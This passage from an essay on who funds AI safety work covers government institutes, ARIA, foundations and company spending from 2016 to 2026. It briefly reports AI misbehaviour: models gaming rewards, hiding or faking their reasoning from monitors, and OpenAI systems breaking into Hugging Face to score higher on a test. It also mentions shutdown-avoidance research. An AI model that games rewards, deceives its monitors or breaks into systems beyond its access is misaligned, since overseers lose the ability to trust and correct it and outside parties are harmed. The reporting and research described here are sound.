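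Members of Congress wanted to keep the centre but had not settled its budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously in June for a bill to give the centre a basis in law, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. The lack of opposition suggests that supporting the work carried little political risk by 2026.

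Canada followed in November 2024 with an institute funded with C$50 million over five years. It funds university research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and work on the government's own priorities through the National Research Council. Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and set aside A$29.9 million for it, mainly to assess advanced systems and advise the government.

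| Programme | Started | Money announced | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, formerly a taskforce | 2023 | £100m at first; £120m more in October 2026 | Testing models, safety research |
| US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | $20m, partly from private donors | University research |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 2023 | Up to $10m for fiscal 2026; $28m requested for 2027 | Testing models, standards |
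| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | 2024 | £59m | Mathematical guarantees of safety |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | C$50m over five years | University and government research |
| Alignment Project | 2025 | £15m, later £27m, partly from companies and foundations | Grants for alignment research |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | 2025 | A$29.9m | Testing models, advice to government |

The sums are not directly comparable, since some cover several years and others are additions to an existing budget, but they show that governments preferred to spend on testing. The British institute, which mainly does testing, received far more than the programmes that only fund research. Every programme in the table started after ChatGPT was released, which fits well with Weisbrod's theory that a government supplies little of a public good until the median voter wants it.

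Yearly budgets turned out to be a problem mainly in the United States. Canada committed five years of funding at once, and the British Treasury normally plans departments' spending several years ahead. In mid-2026, by contrast, the White House had requested $28 million for CAISI and a House bill proposed $20 million, but neither amount was certain.

### ARIA as a test of agency design

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the best evidence on whether the constraints are inherent in government or result from how most agencies work. Parliament created it in 2022 with £800 million. Its founding Act allows it to give particular weight to the possible benefits of research that carries a high risk of failure, and bars ministers from dissolving it for ten years. ARIA is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so journalists cannot use that Act to look for embarrassing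 grants.

The agency avoids review panels as well. It hires programme directors for a few years at a time, gives each a large budget, and lets them pick projects according to a thesis they have published. This is much closer to how Open Philanthropy worked than to how the National Institutes of Health works.

This freedom makes possible programmes such as Safeguarded AI, designed by David Dalrymple, who came to ARIA from AI safety research at Oxford. In his proposal, experts write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and state precisely what must never happen there. An AI system then has to produce a plan for running the grid, along with a proof that, according to the model, the plan will not let any of those things happen. Engineers would not have to understand or trust the AI, because a separate, much simpler program would check the proof and reject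 any plan without a valid one.

Many researchers doubt that this could work outside a few well-understood settings. People would have to describe the relevant part of the world accurately enough for the proof to apply in practice, which is hard for a power grid and perhaps impossible for a conversation with a person. A standard review panel might well have rejected the idea for that reason, but ARIA gave it £59 million, more than ten times Open Philanthropy's original grant to the Berkeley centre.

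So a government can design an agency that funds unusual and slow work on AI safety. In the earlier example of comparative advantage, the state gained the advantage in speculative research by becoming better at it. ARIA is a real attempt by a state to improve in this way, although it is too early to know whether its Safeguarded AI programme will succeed.

DARPA's record shows the limits of this explanation. DARPA was the model for ARIA, and by 2016 it already had a long tradition of risky projects and gave its programme managers wide discretion. It funded explainable AI and gave Russell a small grant, but did not start a programme on catastrophic risk. Its military purpose may partly explain this, but freedom to take risks also does not determine which risks an agency will choose. ARIA funded AI safety in 2024 partly because it had hired someone who believed in it, and there were few such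 people to hire in 2016. Agencies also had less reason to look for them before ChatGPT.

### Elections and new names

Britain has changed its governing party once and its prime minister twice since Sunak founded the institute. Labour won the July 2024 election and kept both the institute and ARIA, although it soon cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised. In November 2026 the Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a point of crediting Sunak for creating the institute and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript that the Labour MP Byrne (2026) published the same day in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

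The institute's purpose shifted in February 2025, when Labour replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) presents the new name as reflecting a broader mandate that covers both safety and security. The change mattered less for catastrophic risk than the new name suggests. A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website discussed possible dangers from AI itself as well as from people misusing it, and promised that the institute would test models from any country.

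By late 2026 loss of control had become a central concern of British policy. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham read MPs part of a 29 November letter from the institute warning that AI might improve too quickly for people to keep it under control. The institute stressed how uncertain this was. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute also told him existing safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. Ten years earlier the White House committee had treated much the same concern as a matter for the distant future.

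The American centre has fared worse. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, then renamed the institute and put more emphasis on helping American companies compete. The House bill would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. It is still impressive that the centre has survived under a president who disliked much of his predecessor's AI policy, but it is less useful to researchers if outsiders cannot read its results or trust its independence.

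Canada's institute has not had a comparable test, because Justin Trudeau's government founded it and Mark Carney, who became prime minister in 2025, belongs to the same party. Australia's institute is too new to have had one.

These cases suggest that state funding is more durable than a sceptic in 2016 might have feared, but that state priorities are less durable. Private funders' priorities can change too, as MacArthur's departure from nuclear security shows. A programme established in law is safer than private funding or other state programmes, because a government needs the legislature's approval to end it. ARIA has that protection, but CAISI did not yet have it in June 2026.

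Public bodies also have to explain themselves in ways that foundations do not. In January 2026 an MP asked which companies had let the institute test their newest models before release, and the minister replied that the government did not give a running commentary (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September the chair of the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that a request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The committee, since renamed, questioned the institute and current and former employees of AI companies at a public hearing in October (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

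This takes staff time, and Karnofsky was right to see it as a burden that philanthropists mostly escape. But there is little sign that it has deterred the British institute from working on AI risk. The MPs wanted the institute to have more influence over the companies. By 2026 the need to satisfy a legislature was pushing officials towards the subject, whereas in 2016 it would probably have kept them away.

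### Powers that money cannot buy

A foundation can pay independent experts to examine an AI model, but a company can refuse them access, show them only the models it chooses, or release a model before they have finished. A government can require access by law and fine or prosecute a company that disobeys. It can also make companies report dangerous incidents and forbid them to release a system. Governments also have secret information about weapons and hostile states that testers need to judge some of the worst risks.

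Britain has not yet used most of these powers. The institute depends on companies' consent. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The MPs found ten gaps in Britain's rules, including no power to halt deployment and no controls on how companies use new models internally before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had reached a similar conclusion in July. It wanted a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

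Supporters of the voluntary system can argue that companies may share more with scientists who have no power to punish them, and that a law requiring today's tests could become obsolete within months. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended voluntary testing after the July incidents but did not rule out legislation. In November, Burnham went further, proposing that independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, check how well developers manage risk, and that developers report incidents rapidly. He told MPs that people at the leading AI companies had said governments needed to intervene.

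The European Union opted for compulsory oversight earlier. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, demand access to them and fine their providers. The Act set these powers to begin in August 2026.

The United States has ended up somewhere in between. In August 2026, the White House completed a framework for testing the most advanced models, which it describes as voluntary but has not published, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. A company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary test when the government requesting it is also a major customer and can make its business difficult in other ways. With such pressure, the government can get quick results without waiting for Congress. But outsiders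 cannot tell which models the framework covers, and the next administration could easily drop it.

National law also has limited reach. Most of the companies with the best models are based in the United States or China, as the British MPs pointed out. Britain could refuse to let a company sell an unsafe model to British customers, but could not easily stop it from training or using one in California. This is why Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an international agreement. A foundation cannot sign such an agreement, but it can pay for the research behind it, as MacArthur did before the Nunn–Lugar Act.

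For now, Britain still relies heavily on the companies' goodwill. Its new biological defence laboratory will receive £100 million from the state and up to £200 million in credits to use AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models the institute tests.

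## What companies were expected to neglect, and what they have funded since

The companies whose goodwill Britain relies on can spend far more on AI safety than any foundation, and a disaster caused by one of their systems would hurt them too. Karnofsky did not explain in 2016 why a rich company with its own future at stake would spend too little. The standard economic explanation is that the company pays the whole cost of the research but gets only part of the benefit.

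### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose a research project would cost $10 million and be worth $1 billion to society because it makes a catastrophe slightly less likely. A company that captures 0.5% of that value, or $5 million, would lose money on the project, so it declines and society misses a net gain of $990 million. A company that captures 5%, or $50 million, goes ahead. The break-even share is the cost divided by the value to society, which here is 1%.

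A company's incentive to fund safety work depends on who benefits. If a safety method makes a chatbot follow instructions better, customers will pay for it. If the method stops a future system from deceiving its operators, it protects billions of people who will never pay the company anything, and rivals can copy the method once it is published. Shareholders also can't lose more than the company is worth. If a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders lose at most a tenth of the damage, so they have too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

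Competition adds to the cost. If the $10 million project also ties up the best researchers and loses the company $60 million in sales to a faster rival, even the company that captures 5% will turn it down. Berger and Oehlsen gave the example of security at AI companies, which takes researchers' time that could go into better models. They quoted Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who thought the leading companies were years away from reliable protection against hackers working for a hostile state.

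A donor can change a company's decision by paying only for the shortfall. In the simple version of the example, the company that captures 0.5% is $5 million short, so a grant of slightly more than that would be enough. The same grant would achieve nothing at the company that captures 5%, which would have done the research anyway. A donor may struggle to tell these companies apart, and both have a reason to say they need the money.

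This suggests a rough forecast that companies will probably pay for safety work that makes a product more useful, prevents scandals, or satisfies customers and regulators. They will probably spend too little on results that rivals can copy, on problems that will appear only in much more capable systems, and on anything likely to give them a reason not to release a product. The forecast could fail if the people in charge care about more than profit, since founders who fear a catastrophe may fund safety work at a loss.

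### Industry in 2016

Companies were already doing some of this work when Karnofsky wrote. OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, with $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Hoffman, Sam Altman (later its chief executive) and others. Even a small part of that would have far exceeded the budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. But the pledges were not set aside for safety, and most of OpenAI's early work went into making AI more capable. OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in its first few years, and it later said donors had given the nonprofit roughly $135 million.

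DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, was studying how to keep AI systems under control. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute published *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They asked whether a system that learns from rewards might learn to stop people from switching it off, since an interruption can cost it reward. They proved that Q-learning, a common learning method, avoids this under certain conditions. Q-learning values an action by the best thing the system could do next, so an interruption that forces it to do something else does not change what it learns. The proof addressed a small part of the shutdown problem that Karnofsky had described in his May essay.

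*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed in June. Dario Amodei wrote it with other researchers at Google, as the research site Contrary Research recounts, and with co-authors at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They imagined a cleaning robot and listed five ways it might go wrong:

- It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- It switches off its camera so that it sees no mess.
- It throws away something valuable because checking with its owner every time would take too long.
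- It experiments with a wet mop near an electrical socket.
- It applies habits it learned in an office to a factory, where they are dangerous.

Each of these stood for a general research problem. All three of Karnofsky's technical advisers helped write the paper, and three days after it came out he added a reference to it in his essay. Philanthropy and industry therefore drew on some of the same people from the start.

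Karnofsky knew that companies were interested and acknowledged that they might pursue "essentially all relevant angles" without him. But he called the labs' interest informal and said there was little dedicated technical work relative to the number of open questions. That was fair in 2016, when the work amounted to a handful of papers rather than a research programme. It was harder to predict what the labs would do later, when they would have much more money and much more to lose by slowing down.

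### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Less than a year later, Open Philanthropy made its largest AI risk grant so far to one of those labs. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) announced $30 million over three years, four times the total it had committed to AI risk by the time of the Berkeley grant. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support instead. In return, Karnofsky would join the board, oversee safety and governance with one other director, and visit about once a week.

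Staff expected the partnership to do more good than the money. They thought safety researchers would need to work inside organisations at the forefront of AI, especially if industry became more important than universities, and that such organisations could make safety research respectable. They thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. They also thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on risks. Because they found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, they preferred to be in a position to react to events rather than bet on one line of research.

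When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017, staff knew of no clear disagreements between the two organisations, though they expected new ones.

This was a sensible way round the donor's problem in the invented example, because a company can offset a safety grant by spending less of its own money on safety, but a director can influence all of its spending. The serious drawback of general support was that it also paid for work on more capable AI, so a funder worried about a race was helping one of the competitors. Open Philanthropy's judgement was also not entirely detached. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Christiano, were among its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

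Staff were right that OpenAI would matter enormously. One question on the grant page was whether the partnership would make a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. That is much harder to judge, because outsiders can see little of what a director achieves from a board seat. OpenAI, whose nonprofit parent is now the OpenAI Foundation, set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

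### Safety work that improves the product

Training on human feedback fits the forecast very well. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a language model it had trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The company could get a more useful product from a model less than a hundredth of the size. After that, companies didn't need grants to persuade them to use the method, and their adoption of it helps explain the boom in publications.

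The method has a weakness that matters more for catastrophic risk than for sales. People can reward the better of two answers only if they can tell which is better, and a system that learns from rewards may find ways to earn them without doing what its designers wanted. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. It reported that models get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable, and that some of the most advanced internal ones hide their reasoning or show a false version to the people monitoring them. This is close to the problem that Karnofsky illustrated with the reward sensor in 2016, and ten years of commercial interest in reliable products have not solved it.

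Interpretability fits the forecast less well. Chris Olah studied the insides of neural networks at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, where he leads a team doing the same work. In 2024 the team identified millions of patterns of activity in one of Anthropic's models, each corresponding to some concept. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. Few customers would have paid for this demonstration, and rivals could read how the team had done it. The forecast implied that such work would be left to foundations, but very little of their money went specifically to interpretability.

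One reason is that Anthropic's founders wanted to do this research. Another is that a company can do it more cheaply than anyone else, because it already has the models, computers and engineers. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, written on behalf of a fund that supports researchers outside the companies, argues that labs favour topics that suit their strengths, such as supervising large models, testing them for dangerous abilities, and some kinds of interpretability. It says they largely neglect alignment theory, interpretability of small models, and resistance to deliberate attacks. The fund was asking for donations to fill these gaps, so it had an interest in finding some, but its account explains Olah's work better than a simple calculation of profit does.

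### Superalignment

OpenAI's Superalignment team directly tested whether a company would fund work on systems that did not yet exist. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to find out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

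The researchers could not experiment on superhuman AI, so they studied a weak model supervising a stronger one instead. They had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label examples, then trained the far more capable GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. They also adjusted the training so that GPT-4 could keep a confident answer when the label contradicted it. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, much better than the weak model but well short of what it could do with correct labels. The result gave some hope that people could usefully supervise a system smarter than they are. OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers working on similar questions.

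Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year plan. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told reporters that it had never received close to 20%. Some of its members continued safety research elsewhere at OpenAI, and Leike went to Anthropic to lead similar work.

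Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised share of its computing power would soon have shrunk, because the promise covered a fixed amount. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that OpenAI's spending on computing has been tripling each year. At that rate, an amount equal to 20% of one year's spending is about 7% of the next year's and 2% of the following year's. A foundation that promises five years of funding can also let a grantee down, but it has no product team competing for the same computers.

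### Gaps in what the companies study

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a joint AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. It started with just over $10 million for outside researchers, part of it from several philanthropists, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Britain had committed £100 million to its taskforce six months earlier. The fund focused on tests for dangerous abilities and on red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. All four companies had good reason to fund this work jointly because they needed such tests for their own products.

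The best evidence on neglected topics comes from *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Companies may keep some safety research secret, so the authors also considered how much a company stood to gain from each kind of work. They found three topics with few or no papers and little prospect of a stronger incentive:

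- model organisms, which are AI systems that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study how it happens;
- multi-agent safety, which deals with what can go wrong when many AI systems interact;
- safety by design, which means building systems whose structure guarantees certain limits on their behaviour.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme falls under the last of these topics, so a government has since put £59 million into work that companies had left alone. But Anthropic has published several studies of model organisms since 2024, although companies were not expected to have much reason to do so. A donor who relies on a list of neglected topics has to keep checking it, because a company can fill a gap within months once its managers see a use for the work.

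Safety's share of each company's publications is harder to interpret. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind, and fell steadily at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. Anthropic's share could have fallen without any decline in its safety research, because the company had begun to sell popular products and write about them. Counting posts also gives a short announcement the same weight as a year's work.

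### What the companies disclose

No outsider has a firm figure for what the leading companies spend on safety. People usually estimate it by guessing how many employees work on safety and multiplying by the cost of each. A team of 10 to 40 people at $600,000 each would cost $6 million to $24 million a year, excluding computing costs. The estimate also depends on who counts as a safety employee, since an engineer who stops a chatbot from insulting customers may be on the safety team without doing anything to prevent a catastrophe.

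Anthropic has published one of the few figures from inside a company, estimating that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI systems doing research on AI used about 12%. The company released its estimates in September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in which it proposed letting the public follow how labs divide their computing power.

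Anthropic measured the 6% itself, over one week. The figure leaves out salaries, which could be a large part of the cost of theoretical work or interpretability. It also can't be converted into dollars from public figures. Josh You put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that includes the computers that serve customers, so 6% of it would be far too high an estimate. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks. That may be true of its staff even if safety work uses little computing.

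In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring had increased the computing it needed by about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The extra computing is used to monitor AI systems at work rather than for research, so the figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 6% or with the 20% OpenAI once promised the Superalignment team. But it does show that a company will accept a large, ongoing increase in computing after a frightening incident.

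Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled a lab that divides its computers between customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. If the lab moves computers from customers to safety, new capabilities arrive on the same dates but customers get worse service. If it takes them from capability research, safety researchers have more time but customers wait longer for better models. In the model, moving computers from customers to safety early on cut an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and an assumed 25% chance to 14%. These numbers depend on guesses about how well safety research works, but they clearly illustrate the market failure, in which everyone would share the benefit of lower risk while the lab and its customers would bear the burden. In Gan's model, a regulator imposes the trade-off.

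### Slowing down alone

Delaying a new model is the safety measure companies should be least willing to take alone. Suppose two companies each earn $3 billion if both slow down and $2 billion if both race. If only one races, it earns $4 billion and its rival earns $1 billion. In this prisoner's dilemma, each company earns more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each earns $1 billion less than if both had slowed down.

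Many people inside the companies describe their position this way. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development. Their names are public, and many of them might lose money if progress slowed, so the statement is better evidence than the private conversations Open Philanthropy relied on in 2016.

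Yet companies did slow down in 2026. That July, OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. This pause fits the forecast, because a company has obvious selfish reasons to stop after its systems attack another business. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

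Anthropic's delay is a harder test, because the company said that no incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its lead at many points for its mission. He also announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He called six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary.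 As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

The delay probably did little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had modelled a median effect of two to three days, which the group thought slightly too low. The effect was small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its other research. The group expected that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, AI that could do nearly all office work would arrive about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is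 not an independent check.

These estimates leave out some possible benefits of the six weeks. If Anthropic used the time to make its next model much harder to steal, that would be worth something even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day. But by these estimates, a company acting alone bears a large commercial cost to gain the world only a few days.

Amodei thinks companies can get back some of what they put into good behaviour, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the invented example, a safety project that attracts excellent recruits might raise the company's share of the benefit above 1%. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he admits that the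 strategy works best for a leading company and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

Anthropic's legal form lets its directors give some weight to benefits that will never earn the company money, but does not specify how much to spend on them. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people the company affects and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also read it as ruling out a slowdown that the rest of the industry did not join, though Amodei announced one a month later.

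Employees are less confident in their leaders. Some of the employees Mills spoke to feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Many no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The sources were anonymous and may not be typical of thousands of employees, but they know more than outsiders about what the companies do when safety and profit conflict.

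Amodei does not want to rely on voluntary action. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic would lose much less by waiting if all its American rivals had to wait too. Lifland welcomed most of the proposal, but estimated that this wait would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

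## What foundations pay for now that states and companies spend too

By 2026 governments and AI companies were both paying for work that a few private donors had funded almost alone ten years earlier. The largest of those donors, Coefficient Giving, was still expanding. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it was on track in September 2026 to commit over $1 billion that year, including $352 million in August. At that pace, it was committing about as much every three days as Open Philanthropy had committed to AI risk in total by the time of its Berkeley grant in 2016.

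### Whether governments overtook donors

The 2026 dataset behind the arXiv counts of safety papers also covers the field's funding, and its compiler concluded that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. If so, governments would already have taken over from the foundations that started the field, much as the federal government once took over funding American basic research.

The dataset's totals support a weaker claim, that governments had overtaken Open Philanthropy but not philanthropy as a whole. Of the $764 million in grants and programme budgets it covers, philanthropists supplied about $415 million, including $177 million from Open Philanthropy. Governments supplied about $339 million, and the AI companies' joint fund supplied the remaining $9 million.

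The count also misses much of what donors gave. The compiler included only grants whose amount, recipient and year were known, and found about $335 million from all sources between the start of 2024 and mid-2026. Coefficient committed more than that in 2025 alone. Coefficient's public database omits some of its largest grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for applicants and donors, mentions one grant of $160 million and another of more than $70 million that are missing from the database.

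Another estimate supports this. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy put philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, roughly 20 times what it thought philanthropists had given to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies they gave $450 million to $750 million to AI safety and security in 2024, more than the dataset records from all funders over two and a half years. Open Philanthropy was appealing for more donors, so it had no reason to exaggerate how much the field already received.

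Even the claim about 2023 depends on how a multi-year budget is counted. The compiler counted Britain's first £100 million (about $125 million) as a single sum. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety, and donors gave about $42 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mainly Jaan Tallinn's money. By that count, the British government alone outspent both combined. But the British institute's budget has since been about £50 million ($63 million) a year, and at that rate the two private funders together gave more.

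Some of the money counted as government funding came from private donors. The compiler noted this for the Alignment Project and the National Science Foundation's safety programme, but still counted both in full in the government total.

For a rough one-year comparison, government funding comes to about $200 million. That includes £50 million for the British institute, one year's share of the Canadian and Australian institutes' budgets, and $10 million for the American centre. It also includes the full budgets of ARIA's Safeguarded AI, the National Science Foundation programme and two smaller American and European programmes, as though the agencies had spent them all in one year. Adding all of the £120 million that Britain promised its institute in October 2026 brings the total to about $350 million.

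| Payer | Sum | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | $168m committed | Some grants last several years |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351m committed | Some grants last several years |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $1bn expected | Estimate from September |
| Twelve other private funders, 2026 | About $850m expected | Targets and guesses, with some overlap |
| Governments, generous estimate for one year | $200m, or $350m with Britain's new money | Leaves out secret work and general research grants |
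| AI companies | No reliable figure | Companies rarely disclose safety spending |

Coefficient's $1 billion in commitments, like the governments' budgets, must be converted to a yearly figure. If paid out evenly over three years, it would come to about $333 million a year, close to the highest figure for governments. The other private funders add a good deal, but their total is the least certain number in the table. It includes $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, which said in June that it was finalising a list of AI grants but had still not published it by 1 November. The foundation's programme also covers biological defence, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

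So governments have probably not overtaken philanthropy, though they now spend enough to be worth comparing with it. Nobody outside the companies can say where the companies rank. They could easily be first, since 1% of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would be about $100 million.

In 2016 a donor could justify funding almost any useful work on AI risk by pointing out that hardly anyone else would. Now that governments and companies have their own budgets for it, a foundation needs a separate reason for each kind of work it supports.

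### Independent tests

METR, an American nonprofit, measures how much AI systems can do on their own and how dangerous this might be. In February and March 2026, it studied whether AI agents that companies use internally might act against their developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text, as described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

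A company could easily afford this work, but readers would have little reason to believe an assessor it had hired. This is a version of Hansmann's contract failure, because the public cannot watch the tests and has to trust whoever ran them. METR therefore relies on donations. It says its first large institutional support came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organiser TED, and it also lists several foundations and people from the trading firm Jane Street as donors. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once said it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but it now refuses money from anyone employed by a frontier lab.

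The case against leaving the work to governments is weaker, since governments already do some of it. The British institute tests models and helps fund METR. But a minister can decline to tell Parliament which companies have given the institute access, and the American centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. A nonprofit with several funders can publish results that a government would rather withhold, though it still has to satisfy the companies that give it access.

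Donors can have conflicts of interest too, so charitable funding alone does not make an evaluator independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, pointed out that Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and that Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspected that Coefficient had supported METR indirectly by giving $10 million to RAND, a research organisation that tests AI for misuse. The grant record reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* describes a three-year gift for RAND's own work on Canary, a project to develop and run such tests, and does not mention METR. Gyges admitted having no proof of an understanding between them.

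### Public data

Epoch AI collects figures on AI that anyone can use, such as how much computing power companies have and how fast models are improving. Coefficient's staff recommended a $68 million renewal over three years, more than double its support over the previous four years. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22,732,096 of general support in October 2026, about a third of the $68 million, so Coefficient appears to be paying in yearly instalments. Earlier that year, Coefficient gave $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres.

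Investors and AI companies would pay well for some of this information if nobody else had it. Publishing it for free destroys most of that value, but lets journalists, officials and rival researchers check claims about AI. Open Philanthropy argued in 2025 that there was often little commercial incentive to produce public data on frontier models.

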